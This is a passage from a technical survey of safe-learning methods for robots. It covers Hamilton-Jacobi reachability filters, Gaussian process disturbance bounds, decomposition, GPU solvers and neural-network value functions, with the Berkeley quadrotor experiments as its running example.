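The level-set guarantee is the strongest. If the disturbance bound $D(x)$ is correct everywhere on one level set of $V$, at a level between zero and the robot's current value, the safe policy will keep the robot safe forever. The proof does not include a way to check this condition. The guarantee also covers disturbances that change over time, as long as they stay within the bound on that level set, because the opponent in the game can already change the disturbance at any moment.

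The global rule replaces this condition with a probability. If the safe policy takes over when confidence is exactly at the threshold $\gamma_0$, the robot stays safe forever with a probability of at least $\gamma_0$. But one surprising measurement can lower the confidence from 0.9 to 0.6, and with a threshold of 0.8 the guarantee at takeover is then only 0.6. The proof also covers only one disturbance bound. Each recomputation produces a new bound with its own risk, and ten bounds with an independent 5% risk each would have a combined risk of 40%. None of the Berkeley flights used the global rule.

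The local rule, which the later flights used, guarantees much less. If the safe policy acts now, the probability that $V$ does not fall at this moment is at least the local confidence $\lambda(x)$. One way to extend such a guarantee to a whole flight is to add up the risks of all the control periods. A one-minute flight at 30 Hz has 1,800 periods, so a total risk of 5% would allow about 0.003% per period, whereas a local threshold of 0.8 allows 20%. The real danger is far smaller than this sum, because a drop in $V$ need not lead to a crash and the risks in neighbouring periods overlap heavily, but the local rule does not quantify it.

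### The assumptions and what breaks them

| Assumption | What breaks it | What the robot loses |
|---|---|---|
| The robot measures its full state | Noisy or late velocity estimates | All three guarantees |
| The disturbance depends only on the state | A fan, a draining battery, a fault that varies with thrust | Both probabilities; the level-set guarantee survives while the disturbance stays within the bound |
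| The motion and the disturbance change without jumps (Lipschitz continuity) | Contact with an object | All three guarantees |
| The robot starts inside a safe set that isn't empty | A very wide bound, or an update that leaves the robot outside the new set | All three guarantees |
| The filter acts continuously | A 30 Hz control loop, slow motors | All three, unless the filter switches early enough |
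| The grid solution is accurate | A coarse grid | All three, unless a margin covers the error |
| The Gaussian process describes the disturbance correctly | Badly fitted kernel parameters, outliers | Both probabilities |

A designer can compensate for some of these failures by adding a margin. In the running example, with a bound of ±1.5 m/s², a velocity error of 0.1 m/s during a fall at 3 m/s changes $V$ by about 9 cm. Switching to the safe policy 9 cm earlier offsets this error. A margin also works for the control period and for grid errors of known size.

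Lipschitz continuity means that a quantity can't change by more than a fixed multiple of the distance between two states. Fisac and colleagues need it so that each state and sequence of commands leads to exactly one trajectory. They prove that a bound built from a Gaussian process has this property if the kernel and the prior mean do, so the remaining question is whether the real disturbance has it too. Most airflow satisfies the condition, but the multiple can be very large. If the disturbance changes by 3 m/s² over 5 cm at the edge of a jet of air, the multiple is 60 m/s² per metre. In the earlier example, a disturbance 0.15 m/s² inside the bound was sure to stay inside for 0.05 seconds. At the edge of this jet, that time drops below a thousandth of a second.

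### What a 95% bound covers

The design parameter $p = 0.95$ applies to each state separately. If 20 states were independent, the probability that the bound held at all of them would be

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

Correlation between nearby states makes this less severe. The table shows the joint probability for 20 states when every pair has the same correlation.

| Correlation between states | Probability that the bound holds at all 20 |
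|---|---|
| 0 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 58% |
| 0.9 | 85% |
| 1 | 95% |

The kernel's length scale determines how quickly correlation falls with distance. Before any data, the disturbances at two states have a correlation of 0.61 if the states are one length scale apart and 0.14 if they are two apart. Suppose the disturbance varies only with altitude, with a length scale of 0.5 m. Then the probability that the 95% interval holds at every altitude in the 2.8 m room is at least 69%, by Rice's formula, which gives the average number of times a smooth random curve crosses a given level. With a length scale of 0.1 m, the probability would be roughly a quarter.

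A designer could raise $p$ to compensate. To cover 20 independent states with a joint probability of 95%, each state needs a probability of 99.7%, which widens the interval from 1.96 to about 3.02 standard deviations. Before any data is collected, a quadrotor falling at 3 m/s would then need 1.67 m to stop instead of 1.29 m. The level-set guarantee reduces the problem because the bound has to hold only along one closed loop of states. The global rule already uses the joint probability.

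The 95% is a Bayesian probability, averaged over all the disturbance functions that are possible under the Gaussian process, but the robot faces only one of them. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, argue that safety guarantees need frequentist bounds, which treat the true function as fixed and hold with high probability over the measurement noise. The difference is large when the real disturbance is unusual. For example, if the air changes sharply 10 cm above the floor and the kernel assumes gradual change over half a metre, the interval may miss the true disturbance there nearly every time the flight is repeated.

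### Why fitted intervals can be too narrow

The probabilities also assume that the kernel parameters are correct. Fitting the variance to a short flight in calm air can make the bound too narrow in places the robot has never visited.

The length scale can cause the same error. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2021) explains that with few measurements, short and long length scales often fit the data about equally well. The usual procedure keeps only the value that makes the data most probable. If that value is too long, the error bars widen too slowly with distance from the data.

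For the earlier example, with a single residual of 0.4 m/s² measured at 1.5 m, the table shows the interval at the floor for three length scales.

| Length scale (m) | 95% interval at the floor (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.50 to 1.50 |
| 1.5 | −1.03 to 1.45 |
| 3.0 | −0.55 to 1.16 |

One measurement isn't enough to distinguish these length scales, but choosing the longest reduces the bound on the downward push at the floor by almost two thirds. Refitting after every batch may later correct a bound that is too narrow, but the robot has to fly with it until then.

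Capone and colleagues use a range of plausible length scales instead of a single value. They multiply the error bar for the shortest length scales by a factor that depends on the width of the range. If the length scales for altitude and velocity are each uncertain by a factor of two, the multiplier is 2. Their proof also adds an allowance for the shift in the estimate itself. For 300 residuals with a typical size of 0.4 m/s² and noise of 0.3 m/s², this allowance is 46 standard deviations before the multiplier is applied. They permit a smaller allowance if a direct comparison shows that the estimate barely changes across the range, so in practice the method relies on that comparison.

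A simpler correction is to check the intervals against data that the fit didn't use. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) widens the error bars until the intervals contain at least 95% of these held-out values. If the original intervals contained only 80%, and the errors were normally distributed, the error bars would have to grow by about half. This takes little computation and would probably have helped in the Berkeley flights. But the held-out data come from states the robot has already visited, so good coverage there is only weak evidence that the intervals are reliable in the last half-metre above the floor.

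### Bounds that hold everywhere at once

The uniform error bound $\eta(x)$, introduced earlier, avoids the gap between one state and all states. For a Gaussian process it usually has the form

$$\eta(x) = \beta_N\,\sigma(x),$$

where $N$ is the number of measurements and $\beta_N$ depends on the allowed failure probability $\delta$. The factor $\beta_N$ takes the place of the 1.96 in the Berkeley interval. According to Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, Srinivas and colleagues published the first frequentist bound of this kind for Gaussian processes in 2010, and Chowdhury and Gopalan improved it significantly in 2017. Both versions depend on the most information that any $N$ measurements could provide, which is hard to calculate. They are also so cautious that engineers usually put in a constant such as 2 or 3 instead, which voids the guarantee.

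Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe made the bound usable by calculating it from the measurements actually taken:

$$\beta_N = B + R\,\sqrt{\log\det\!\big(K_N + \bar\lambda I\big) - 2\log\delta}.$$

Here $K_N$ is the covariance matrix for the measured states, $R$ bounds the noise, and $\bar\lambda$ is the larger of 1 and the noise variance used in the regression. The constant $B$ is an upper bound on the true function's norm, which measures how large and how wiggly the function is relative to the kernel. If the kernel's variance is 1, a single bump with the kernel's shape and a height of 2 has a norm of 2. A function that varies over distances much shorter than the kernel's length scale has a far larger norm, or no finite norm.

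They tested the formula on 50 random functions, with 10,000 noisy data sets for each. The factor came to 4.45 for a 1% failure probability and 4.88 for 0.01%, and the intervals contained the whole function every time. Factors this large make the intervals more than twice as wide as the Berkeley ones. If a factor of 4.45 applied to the quadrotor, then before collecting any data it would need 2.8 m to stop a fall at 3 m/s, the full height of the room. After one residual of 0.4 m/s² in the constant example, it would need 1.10 m instead of 0.94 m. The uniform bound therefore adds the most stopping distance when the robot has the least data, and a designer would probably have to begin with a bound from some other source.

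The formula still assumes a correct kernel, although assuming too short a length scale does not invalidate the guarantee. When Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe assumed a length scale that was too long (0.5 instead of the true 0.2), 6 of the 50 functions fell outside their intervals more often than the allowed 1%. A more robust version of the formula gave intervals that again contained every function, but they were at least ten times wider. Their paper leaves fitted kernel parameters, which the Berkeley system uses, as an open problem.

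#### The constant nobody knows

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues examined how such bounds behave in SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes settings such as a controller's gains by trial and error, trying only values that a Gaussian process predicts to be safe. They first tested the common shortcut of using two standard deviations as the bound on 100 random functions. On average, 27% of the data sets produced an interval that missed the function somewhere. The rate varied widely between functions, and the test was demanding because all the samples came from one quarter of the range over which the interval had to hold.

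They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function with a norm of 10:

| Factor used by the algorithm | Runs that tried an unsafe value |
|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 2,862 |
| Uniform bound with the correct norm, 10 | 0 |
| Uniform bound with a norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |

The uniform bound had an allowed failure rate of 1%, or 100 runs. With the wrong norm, the algorithm failed thirteen times as often as that. The formula therefore works, but only if someone supplies a valid limit on the norm, and the researchers found no way to derive one from the facts engineers usually have. Choosing a huge value to be safe can stop exploration altogether. In a later summary, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude that nobody can ensure that such algorithms are safe in practice as long as safety relies on this norm.

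This criticism partly applies to the Berkeley bound. The bound uses 1.96 standard deviations, almost the same as the shortcut that failed, and reading the resulting safe set as 95% certain is the mistake that these experiments expose. Fisac and colleagues don't make that claim, and their check during flight allows for the bound being wrong. SafeOpt has no comparable backup check.

Estimating the norm from data is difficult because any finite set of samples gives only a lower bound. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) presents a method that deliberately overestimates the norm, with a safety proof, while *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) still assumes that an upper bound is known. The newest method, from *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026), computes the norm for increasingly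 dense samples and extrapolates to where it levels off. This method needs noise-free samples that are safe to collect, and it excludes the squared exponential kernel, so it would not work on the Berkeley quadrotor as it stands.

#### Replacing the norm with something measurable

*Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) derives an error bound from the Gaussian process prior, without using the norm. This suits the Bayesian view that the Berkeley group already takes. A survey, *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), notes that this approach avoids a weakness of norm-based bounds, which become less effective as the kernel gets smoother, but it recommends non-Bayesian bounds for systems that need robust safety guarantees.

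*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* proposes relying on two limits that engineers can interpret: how fast the unknown function can change, and how large the noise can be. Applied to the quadrotor, this is simple arithmetic. Suppose the disturbance changes by at most 0.5 m/s² per metre of altitude, and the measurement noise never exceeds 0.9 m/s². One residual of 0.4 m/s² at 1.5 m then limits the disturbance at the floor, 1.5 m below, to

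$$0.4 \pm (0.9 + 0.5 \times 1.5),$$

or −1.25 to 2.05 m/s². If both limits are right, this bound is certain at every altitude, and its worst downward push is smaller than the Gaussian process's 1.5 m/s² for a length scale of 0.5 m. Fisac and colleagues already assume that some limit on the rate of change exists. This approach requires a number for it before the first flight, because measuring it would mean flying in places that may not be safe. The edge of an air jet could easily exceed a limit chosen for still air.

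Uniform bounds are still improving. In *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026) derive a tight bound for disturbances with several components, which holds with certainty if the noise is bounded. They demonstrate it on an example inspired by quadrotor flight. The choice of bound can also affect whether a controller works. In a simulated task with one state variable, *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compared three bounds and found that an older one by Abbasi-Yadkori, which kept SafeOpt safe in all 10,000 runs, gave the lowest success rate.

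### When the disturbance changes during the flight

The fan test broke the assumption that the disturbance depends only on the state, because the fan changed the disturbance at a given altitude and speed. The Gaussian process treated the old and new measurements as readings of one unchanging function, so its confidence values near the fan were not reliable probabilities, though they were still useful as an alarm. The level-set guarantee may have covered the flight anyway. If the bound of ±2 m/s² still held on some level set above the worst of the airflow, the safe policy was certain to hold the vehicle there.

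Fisac and colleagues handle slowly changing conditions by adding time as another input to the Gaussian process. With a time scale of 10 seconds, a reading from 10 seconds ago has a correlation of 0.61 with the present, and one from 30 seconds ago has almost none. The bound therefore widens again in places the robot hasn't visited recently.

The Berkeley flights didn't include time as an input, and including it would have helped only partly with the fan. Because the kernel assumes gradual change, a reading taken one second before the switch would still have a correlation of 0.995 with the present. The safety analysis also has to cover the future. In the constant example, one residual narrows the present interval to between −0.20 and 0.89 m/s², but 20 seconds ahead the interval would have widened to between −1.44 and 1.53 m/s². A game without a time limit would therefore have to use nearly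 the original bound, and the robot would gain little from learning. A shorter game might be enough for a quadrotor, which can stop a fall in under a second, but it would no longer guarantee safety for ever.

### What other methods guarantee

The guarantees of other safe-learning methods are hard to rank because they cover different things and hold under different conditions. The table includes two recent examples. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a recovery-based shield, and *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that adapts to hidden parameters such as friction.

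| Approach | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, level-set guarantee | No failure, ever | The bound holds on one level set |
| Berkeley, global rule | No failure, ever, with probability at least $\gamma_0$ | The Gaussian process is correct |
| Berkeley, local rule | $V$ does not fall at this moment, with probability at least $\lambda(x)$ | The Gaussian process is correct |
| Expected-cost constraints | Average cost stays within a budget | Training has converged |
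| Lyapunov regions of attraction | Return to a stable state, with high probability if the model is learned | The robot starts inside the region |
| Predictive safety filters | Constraints hold at every step, with high probability if the model is learned | A safe plan exists at the start, and the model's error bound holds |
| Recovery-based shielding | No failure over a set number of steps, with a chosen probability | A backup controller with a known safe region, and accurate error bars |
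| Hidden-parameter shielding | A limit on the long-run share of unsafe steps | Accurate error margins, and a safe action always available |

Oh and colleagues object to expected-cost constraints because they permit failures in individual runs. If a crash costs 1 and the budget is 0.001 per run, the constraint allows an average of one crash per thousand runs. In one of Goodall and Belardinelli's simulated obstacle tasks, an expected-cost method earned the highest average reward, 34.2, but had a measured safety probability of zero. Another expected-cost method earned 15.3 and was safe 94% of the time. Goodall and Belardinelli's own shield earned 22.9 with no violations at the end of training. The shield had one advantage in this comparison, because the expected-cost methods had to learn without a backup controller.

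A Lyapunov function is a quantity, similar to energy, that decreases as the robot moves. It identifies a region of attraction, the states from which a controller returns the robot to rest. This guarantees stability, but Fisac and colleagues point out that concurrent work using Gaussian processes with Lyapunov functions did not consider state constraints. A quadrotor could hit the floor on its way back to a stable hover, unless the designer also keeps the region of attraction clear of the floor.

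Predictive filters can give a guarantee close to that of the global rule. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe combined their uniform bound with an existing predictive controller for a simulated mass on a spring with unknown friction. Using 100 measurements, they guaranteed with at least 99.9% probability that the system would stay within its limits. They knew the norm of the friction function because they had generated the function themselves, but a robot's designer would not know it.

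Recovery-based shielding is the closest of these to the Berkeley method, since it also combines Gaussian processes with a trusted controller. Before each action, the shield predicts where the robot would go if it took the action and then followed its backup controller for a fixed number of steps. It allows the action only if the predicted states, including their error bars, avoid failure and end in a region where the backup controller can keep the robot. Each approval carries a small risk, and the proof adds these risks up to bound the risk over a whole run, which the Berkeley local rule does not do. With a risk of 0.0001 per step, for example, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with a probability of at least 90%.

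The proof holds only once the Gaussian processes are accurate, and some violations occurred early in training, when a physical robot is most at risk. The Berkeley method handles this period by starting with a cautious bound. Even when the shield is safe, it may not be useful. On a simulated hopping robot with 11 observed variables, it intervened at every step, so the learned policy never had control.

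Kwon and colleagues address the change in conditions that the Berkeley proofs leave out. Their shield estimates the hidden parameters from recent motion, predicts the next state for several candidate actions, and subtracts an error margin from conformal prediction. If $\delta$ is the probability that a prediction error exceeds its margin, the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

$$\delta + \bar\varepsilon\,(1-\delta),$$

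where $\bar\varepsilon$, between 0 and 1, allows for moments when the shield finds no safe action. If it always finds one, $\bar\varepsilon$ is zero. With their setting of $\delta = 0.02$, the limit then permits an average of 20 unsafe steps in every 1,000, which is far too many if one of them can destroy the robot. In simulation, the method kept violations low even when gravity, friction and mass lay outside the range used in training. Kwon and colleagues have not yet tested it on a physical robot.

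## Can the method serve robots with many state variables and update in real time?

The Berkeley quadrotor that updated its safe set in mid-air used a model with two state variables, and each update took about 2 seconds. A model of a quadrotor that also moves sideways needs about ten: position and velocity along three axes, two tilt angles and two tilt rates. The grid is the main obstacle, because each added variable multiplies the number of cells by the number of grid points for that variable. The table assumes 100 points per variable and four bytes per cell.

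| State variables | Cells | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 40 kilobytes |
| 3 | 1 million | 4 megabytes |
| 4 | 100 million | 400 megabytes |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 4 terabytes |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 400 million terabytes |

A finer grid also takes more computation. With four variables, halving the spacing between points gives 2⁴ = 16 times as many points and halves the longest stable time step, so the computation increases 32-fold.

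The Gaussian process also adds computation time, which grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so fitting one minute of flight data takes 216 times as long as fitting ten seconds. A robot with more variables also needs more data because it has more possible states to cover. Suppose one measurement is informative over about one length scale, and each variable spans five length scales. Then 25 measurements cover a two-variable robot, but a ten-variable robot needs almost 10 million.

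### Splitting the robot into smaller problems

In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues split a simulated ten-variable quadrotor into three parts. Near a hover, its motion along the x axis depends on four variables: position, velocity, tilt and tilt rate. None of them appears in the equations for the other two axes. The same is true along y, and the vertical motion has only altitude and velocity. The computer can therefore solve three separate games and combine the results:

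$$V(x) = \min\{V_x,\; V_y,\; V_z\}.$$

An undivided grid with 50 points per variable would have about 10¹⁷ cells. At the team's estimate of a millisecond per cell, the calculation would take 3 million years. After the split, each four-variable part has 5.8 million cells and the vertical part has 10,000.

Decomposition keeps the exact guarantee if the parts are independent, or if they share variables only in permitted ways. The constraints must separate as well. In this simulation they did, because the vehicle had to stay inside a box-shaped room, below a speed limit and within a range of tilts. A pillar in the middle of the room would break this separation, because the same x position would mean a collision at some y positions but not at others. Wind causes a similar difficulty. If gusts along x are strong in only one corner, the x table still has to allow for them at that corner's x positions,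 whatever the y position.

The split also depends on a simplified model in which tilt alone determines sideways acceleration. At the largest commanded tilt of 14 degrees, the model gives 2.4 m/s². But the vehicle can produce thrust of up to 1.4 times its weight, which would raise the real acceleration to about 3.3 m/s². Unless the disturbance bound covers that difference, the guarantee applies only to gentle flight.

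### Starting from the previous solution

Even after the split, an update took about three hours on a 2015 laptop. Herbert and colleagues shortened the update with a warm start, which begins the sweeps from the old $V$ instead of the margin function $l(x)$. If the new bound is close to the old one, most values in the table are already nearly correct.

The effect on the guarantee depends on how the bound has changed. If this leaves the bound wider, the old values are too high, and the sweeps lower them to exactly the new $V$. If the bound has narrowed, the old values are too low, and the sweeps may not raise them all the way to the new $V$. The resulting set then still contains only safe states, but it may leave some out.

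For the falling quadrotor in the earlier examples, the sweeps raise the values fully, because braking to a hover ends in a state whose old value was correct, and that value spreads backwards through the table. The sweeps fail when the table has no safe states, as it would if it were computed during a storm that widened the bound beyond ±5 m/s². As with the table filled with −10 in the earlier grid example, sweeps could never mark a state safe again, so the computer would have to restart from $l(x)$.

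The other addition was to solve the game on a coarse grid first and use the result as the warm start for a fine one. The same argument covers errors in the coarse solution, since sweeps on the fine grid correct values that are too high, and values that are too low can only make the result cautious. The table gives the time for one update after the disturbance bound changed.

| Part | Split only (s) | With warm start (s) | With warm start and coarse grid (s) |
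|---|---|---|---|
| x (4 variables) | 5,752 | 659 | 42 |
| y (4 variables) | 5,535 | 667 | 80 |
| z (2 variables) | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total | 11,288 | 1,327 | 123 |

With the flight simulator and other software also running, an update took 206.6 seconds on average. That is fast enough to update a ten-variable model during operation, but it is about 100 times as long as the Berkeley quadrotor needed. In the simulation, the vehicle was flying a figure eight when wind of up to 3.9 m/s² started in one corner of the room. The filter confined the vehicle to a smaller region for more than three minutes, until the new tables were ready. If the wind had changed again during that time, the new tables would have been out of date when they were ready.

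The same team repeated the two-variable altitude task in simulation, with a neural network as the learning policy. The network learned to track its path reasonably well in about 15 minutes, with the filter active throughout. Then a simulated fan began to blow upwards from the floor, and the filter shrank the permitted region. Unlike in the real fan test, the computer then updated the safe set. The new set accounted for the wind pushing the vehicle away from the floor, so it allowed the vehicle to descend again.

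A warm start cut that update from 2.43 to 0.71 seconds. When the wind had not changed, it cut the average from 2.60 to 0.13 seconds. The warm start hardly helped on the vehicle, because collecting data and fitting the Gaussian process took most of the time.

### Solving the game on a graphics processor

Weekly and Bayen speed up the computation without changing the equations. Their program runs the standard level-set method on a graphics processor, so its output is as reliable as any other grid solution. The table shows how many complete solutions per second it produced on a workstation and on the Nvidia Jetson AGX Thor, a small computer made for robots.

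| Problem | Points per variable | Workstation (per second) | Robot computer (per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 variables, steady wind | 200 | 147 | 54 |
| 2 variables, wind that varies with position | 200 | 74 | 27 |
| 3 variables, pursuit game | 51 | 112 | 35 |
| 3 variables, pursuit game | 101 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 variables, pursuit game | 31 | 61 | 19 |
| 4 variables, pursuit game | 51 | 4.5 | not reported |

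The fastest two-variable solution took 7 milliseconds, almost 300 times less than the 2 seconds on the Berkeley quadrotor. This comparison somewhat overstates the new solver's speedup, because the 2 seconds included fitting the Gaussian process and the hardware was much older. Still, the solver no longer limits how often a small robot can update its safety analysis. A new solution every 7 milliseconds is useful only if the disturbance bound changes that often, and the bound comes from the slower statistical step.

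With four variables, a faster calculation requires a coarser grid. Across a room 5 m wide, 31 grid points are 17 cm apart. The largest error in the tests by Mitchell and colleagues was about one cell, so a careful designer might have to switch to the safe policy 17 cm early. Going from 31 to 51 points made the calculation take 13.5 times as long, close to the factor of twelve predicted by the rule about time steps. Weekly and Bayen recommend decomposition or learned approximations for systems with more than four variables.

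Decomposition and a graphics processor should work well together. The grid with 51 points per variable has 6.8 million cells, slightly more than the grid for each four-variable part of the ten-variable quadrotor, and took 0.22 seconds to solve. If the quadrotor's two games needed a similar number of time steps, both could be solved in under half a second instead of two minutes. Neither team reports trying this. Weekly and Bayen also leave it to future work to test their solver as a safety filter while the disturbance changes.

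### Acting on an unfinished solution

*Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) runs the sweeps while the robot moves, so the robot doesn't have to wait for them to finish. The filter always uses the latest table. When an obstacle appears or the wind changes, the next sweep uses the new margin function or disturbance bound. The method builds on earlier work by Tonkens and Herbert, who repaired hand-written barrier functions in simulation.

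The method guarantees safety only once the values have settled. After a change for the worse, the table may still list some unsafe states as safe, and the robot may be in one of them. A more cautious version first lets values only fall, until the robot can stay inside the set of states still listed as safe, and then lets them rise again. No iteration of this version adds unsafe states to that set, but the robot can still be in a wrongly listed state when the change occurs.

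A third version reduces the computation by updating only the cells near the boundary whose values are still falling, together with their neighbours. It was tested in simulation on a ground robot that discovered obstacles as it drove. On an ordinary processor, this local version avoided collisions in nine of ten runs, while updating every cell was too slow. Solving from scratch each time also led to collisions. The local version can only shrink the safe set, so it can't expand the set when new information shows that more states are safe.

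The team then tested full sweeps on physical robots, using a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card to make 2 to 5 updates a second. A four-wheeled robot backed away from a block that had fallen across its path and found another route. In all ten trials, a small quadrotor avoided an obstacle that had been hidden behind another one. Its table settled again in under 2 seconds. When the filter kept its original map, the quadrotor hit the obstacle every time.

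In the last test, a fan blew across a narrow passage. The quadrotor got through in nine of ten trials with updates and in none without them. Flying through the wind was an advance, since the Berkeley quadrotor had kept away from its fan. But the robot didn't have to learn the disturbance from its own motion, because the team had measured the disturbance bounds for different fan speeds beforehand and a simulated flow sensor signaled to the filter when the wind was present. Motion capture supplied the robot's position, and the model had four state variables.

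### Replacing the grid with a neural network

A walking robot can have 36 state variables that don't separate into independent parts. For such a robot, researchers approximate $V$ with a neural network, which has a fixed number of adjustable weights and learns from a sample of states. This approximation loses the exact guarantee because a network that fits its sample well can be wrong at other states.

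The ordinary backward rule is a poor basis for training, because it has more than one solution. A network starts from arbitrary values and could get stuck at a wrong one, as the table filled with −10 did. In 2019, Fisac, Tomlin and three co-authors proposed a discounted rule that avoids this. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, by Shih, Meier and Rai, adapts it for training. Without a disturbance, the rule is

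$$V(x) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,l(x) + \gamma \min\Big\{\, l(x),\; \max_{u} V(x^+) \Big\},$$

where $x^+$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. It works roughly as if the flight ended at each step with probability $1-\gamma$, and only the margins up to that moment counted.

The first term pulls every estimate towards the real margin, so the effect of a wrong starting value fades. For a vehicle hovering at 1.5 m, with only the floor to consider, the correct value is 1.5 m. If the estimate starts at −10 m and $\gamma$ is 0.9, each update removes at least a tenth of the error, and after 50 updates the estimate is within 6 cm of the correct value. This convergence lets standard reinforcement learning algorithms estimate $V$.

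However, discounting makes dangerous states look safer, because it gives less weight to a crash further ahead. In the running example, a vehicle at 1.5 m that is falling at 3.5 m/s has an exact $V$ of −0.25 m. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the discounted rule gives +0.30 m for $\gamma = 0.9$, −0.18 m for 0.99 and −0.24 m for 0.999. A discount factor of 0.9 would therefore let the learning policy keep control of a vehicle that may be about to crash. A factor of 0.999 gives an almost exact value, but it needs about 5,300 updates to remove as much error as 50 updates do at 0.9.

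#### Training against an opponent

The disturbance comes back into the calculation as a second learner. Oh and colleagues train three networks together in a simulator. The controller network chooses commands. The opponent network sees each command and chooses a disturbance. The critic, $Q(x,u,d)$, estimates the smallest margin the robot will have if it takes command $u$ under disturbance $d$ now and both sides play well afterwards. Training repeats four steps:

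1. The simulator runs the robot with the current controller and opponent, and the computer stores each state $x$, command $u$, disturbance $d$ and next state $x'$.
2. For each stored step, the computer calculates a target,
$$y = (1-\gamma)\,l(x') + \gamma \min\big\{\, l(x'),\; Q(x',u',d') \,\big\},$$
where $u'$ and $d'$ are the choices of the two networks at $x'$.
3. It adjusts the critic's weights to bring $Q(x,u,d)$ closer to $y$.
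4. It adjusts the controller to raise $Q$ and the opponent to lower it.

If the next state is 1.2 m from the floor, the critic's estimate there is 0.4 m and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the target is 0.01 × 1.2 + 0.99 × 0.4 ≈ 0.41 m. Estimates of danger thus spread backwards from states near a crash to the states that lead to them, as they do on a grid.

On a grid, the computer can try every extreme disturbance at every cell. An opponent network has to learn which disturbance is worst, and if it misses that one, the estimated $V$ is too high and overstates how safe the robot is. Oh and colleagues therefore let the opponent learn faster than the controller, so that it stays close to the best response. They then train it further against many controllers saved at various stages of several training runs, because the filter will have to evaluate commands that the final controller would never choose.

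In operation, the filter corrects commands as other barrier filters do, but it requires $Q$ to stay above a chosen fraction of the current $V$. The filter needs no equation of motion because the critic already estimates the consequences of each command. The proof of robustness covers only disturbances similar to those the trained opponent would choose, and it assumes that no small change to the opponent would make it more harmful.

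The quadruped that stayed safe in all 50 simulated trials used this method. There is no exact $V$ to compare against for its 36 state variables, so nobody can say how much of the true safe set the filter recovered. On a pendulum with two variables, Oh and colleagues could compare the learned set with a grid solution, and the two nearly coincided. They started 20 runs near the edge of the learned set, each against the worst disturbance they could calculate, and none failed. Two hand-designed barrier functions also passed this test when runs started from their own, much smaller sets, so the learned set's advantage was its size.

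*DeepReach*, which Bansal and Tomlin published in 2021, trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, without simulated flights. The computer samples states and times, measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation there, and adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch. Unlike adversarial training, this requires a written model of the motion. Weekly and Bayen note that the trained network is fast to query but harder to certify than a grid solution. $V$ can have the wrong sign in some region even when the average mismatch is small.

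#### Testing what the network has learned

Statistical tests can restore part of the guarantee. Oh and colleagues cite conformal prediction after training and faster-than-real-time simulations that check the filter's decisions during operation.

In a simple test after training, a designer picks a threshold, such as $V \ge 0.2$ m, draws random states that the network places above it, and simulates the safe policy from each. If about 6,900 runs all succeed, then with 99.9% confidence fewer than one in 1,000 such states leads to a failure. If some runs fail, the designer raises the threshold and repeats the test with new states. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of state variables, so the test suits robots that have many.

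The result describes the average state, but the reachability guarantee covers every state in the set. A learning policy may repeatedly drive the robot to the boundary, where the network's errors matter most, so failures can be more frequent in use than in the sample. The test also covers only the disturbances the designer simulated. If the opponent doesn't produce the worst disturbance in training, it won't produce it in the test either.

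### Checking a few possible robots at every step

Retraining a learned $V$ in flight takes too long, so new evidence must be incorporated another way. Shih, Meier and Rai train a safe policy whose inputs include an uncertain property of the robot, such as the mass it is carrying. During operation, the robot keeps a probability distribution for that property and narrows it with each measurement. At every step, the computer simulates the safe policy from the present state for a range of plausible masses and records the smallest margin in each simulation. The learning policy keeps control only if the worst of these margins is above a threshold.

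This gives a cautious estimate, because the simulated policy can't do better than the best possible one. The proof covers only the simulated time horizon, and it holds only if the true value is on a finite list that the computer checks completely. Mass can take any value, so in practice the computer checks closely spaced values, without the formal guarantee.

The team compared this with a filter that kept its initial estimate of the mass. The table shows how often simulated robots avoided an obstacle when they started close to danger and that estimate could be far off. Each rate comes from 200 trials.

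| Robot | State variables | Fixed estimate | Updated estimate | Time per safety check (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with two links | 4 | 85% | 99.5% | 0.17 |
| Arm with three links | 6 | 27.5% | 39.5% | 0.25 |
| Quadrotor | 8 | 85% | 95% | 0.10 |

Updating the estimate helped every robot, but the three-link arm still hit the obstacle in most trials. Computing time depends more on how complicated the motion is than on the number of variables. The check takes 0.10 to 0.25 seconds, much less than the 2-second recomputation, but the quadrotor would go through three control periods at 30 Hz before the check finished. The method also represents uncertainty as one fixed number for the whole robot, so it could learn an unknown payload but not wind that exists only near the floor.

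### One safety function for many conditions

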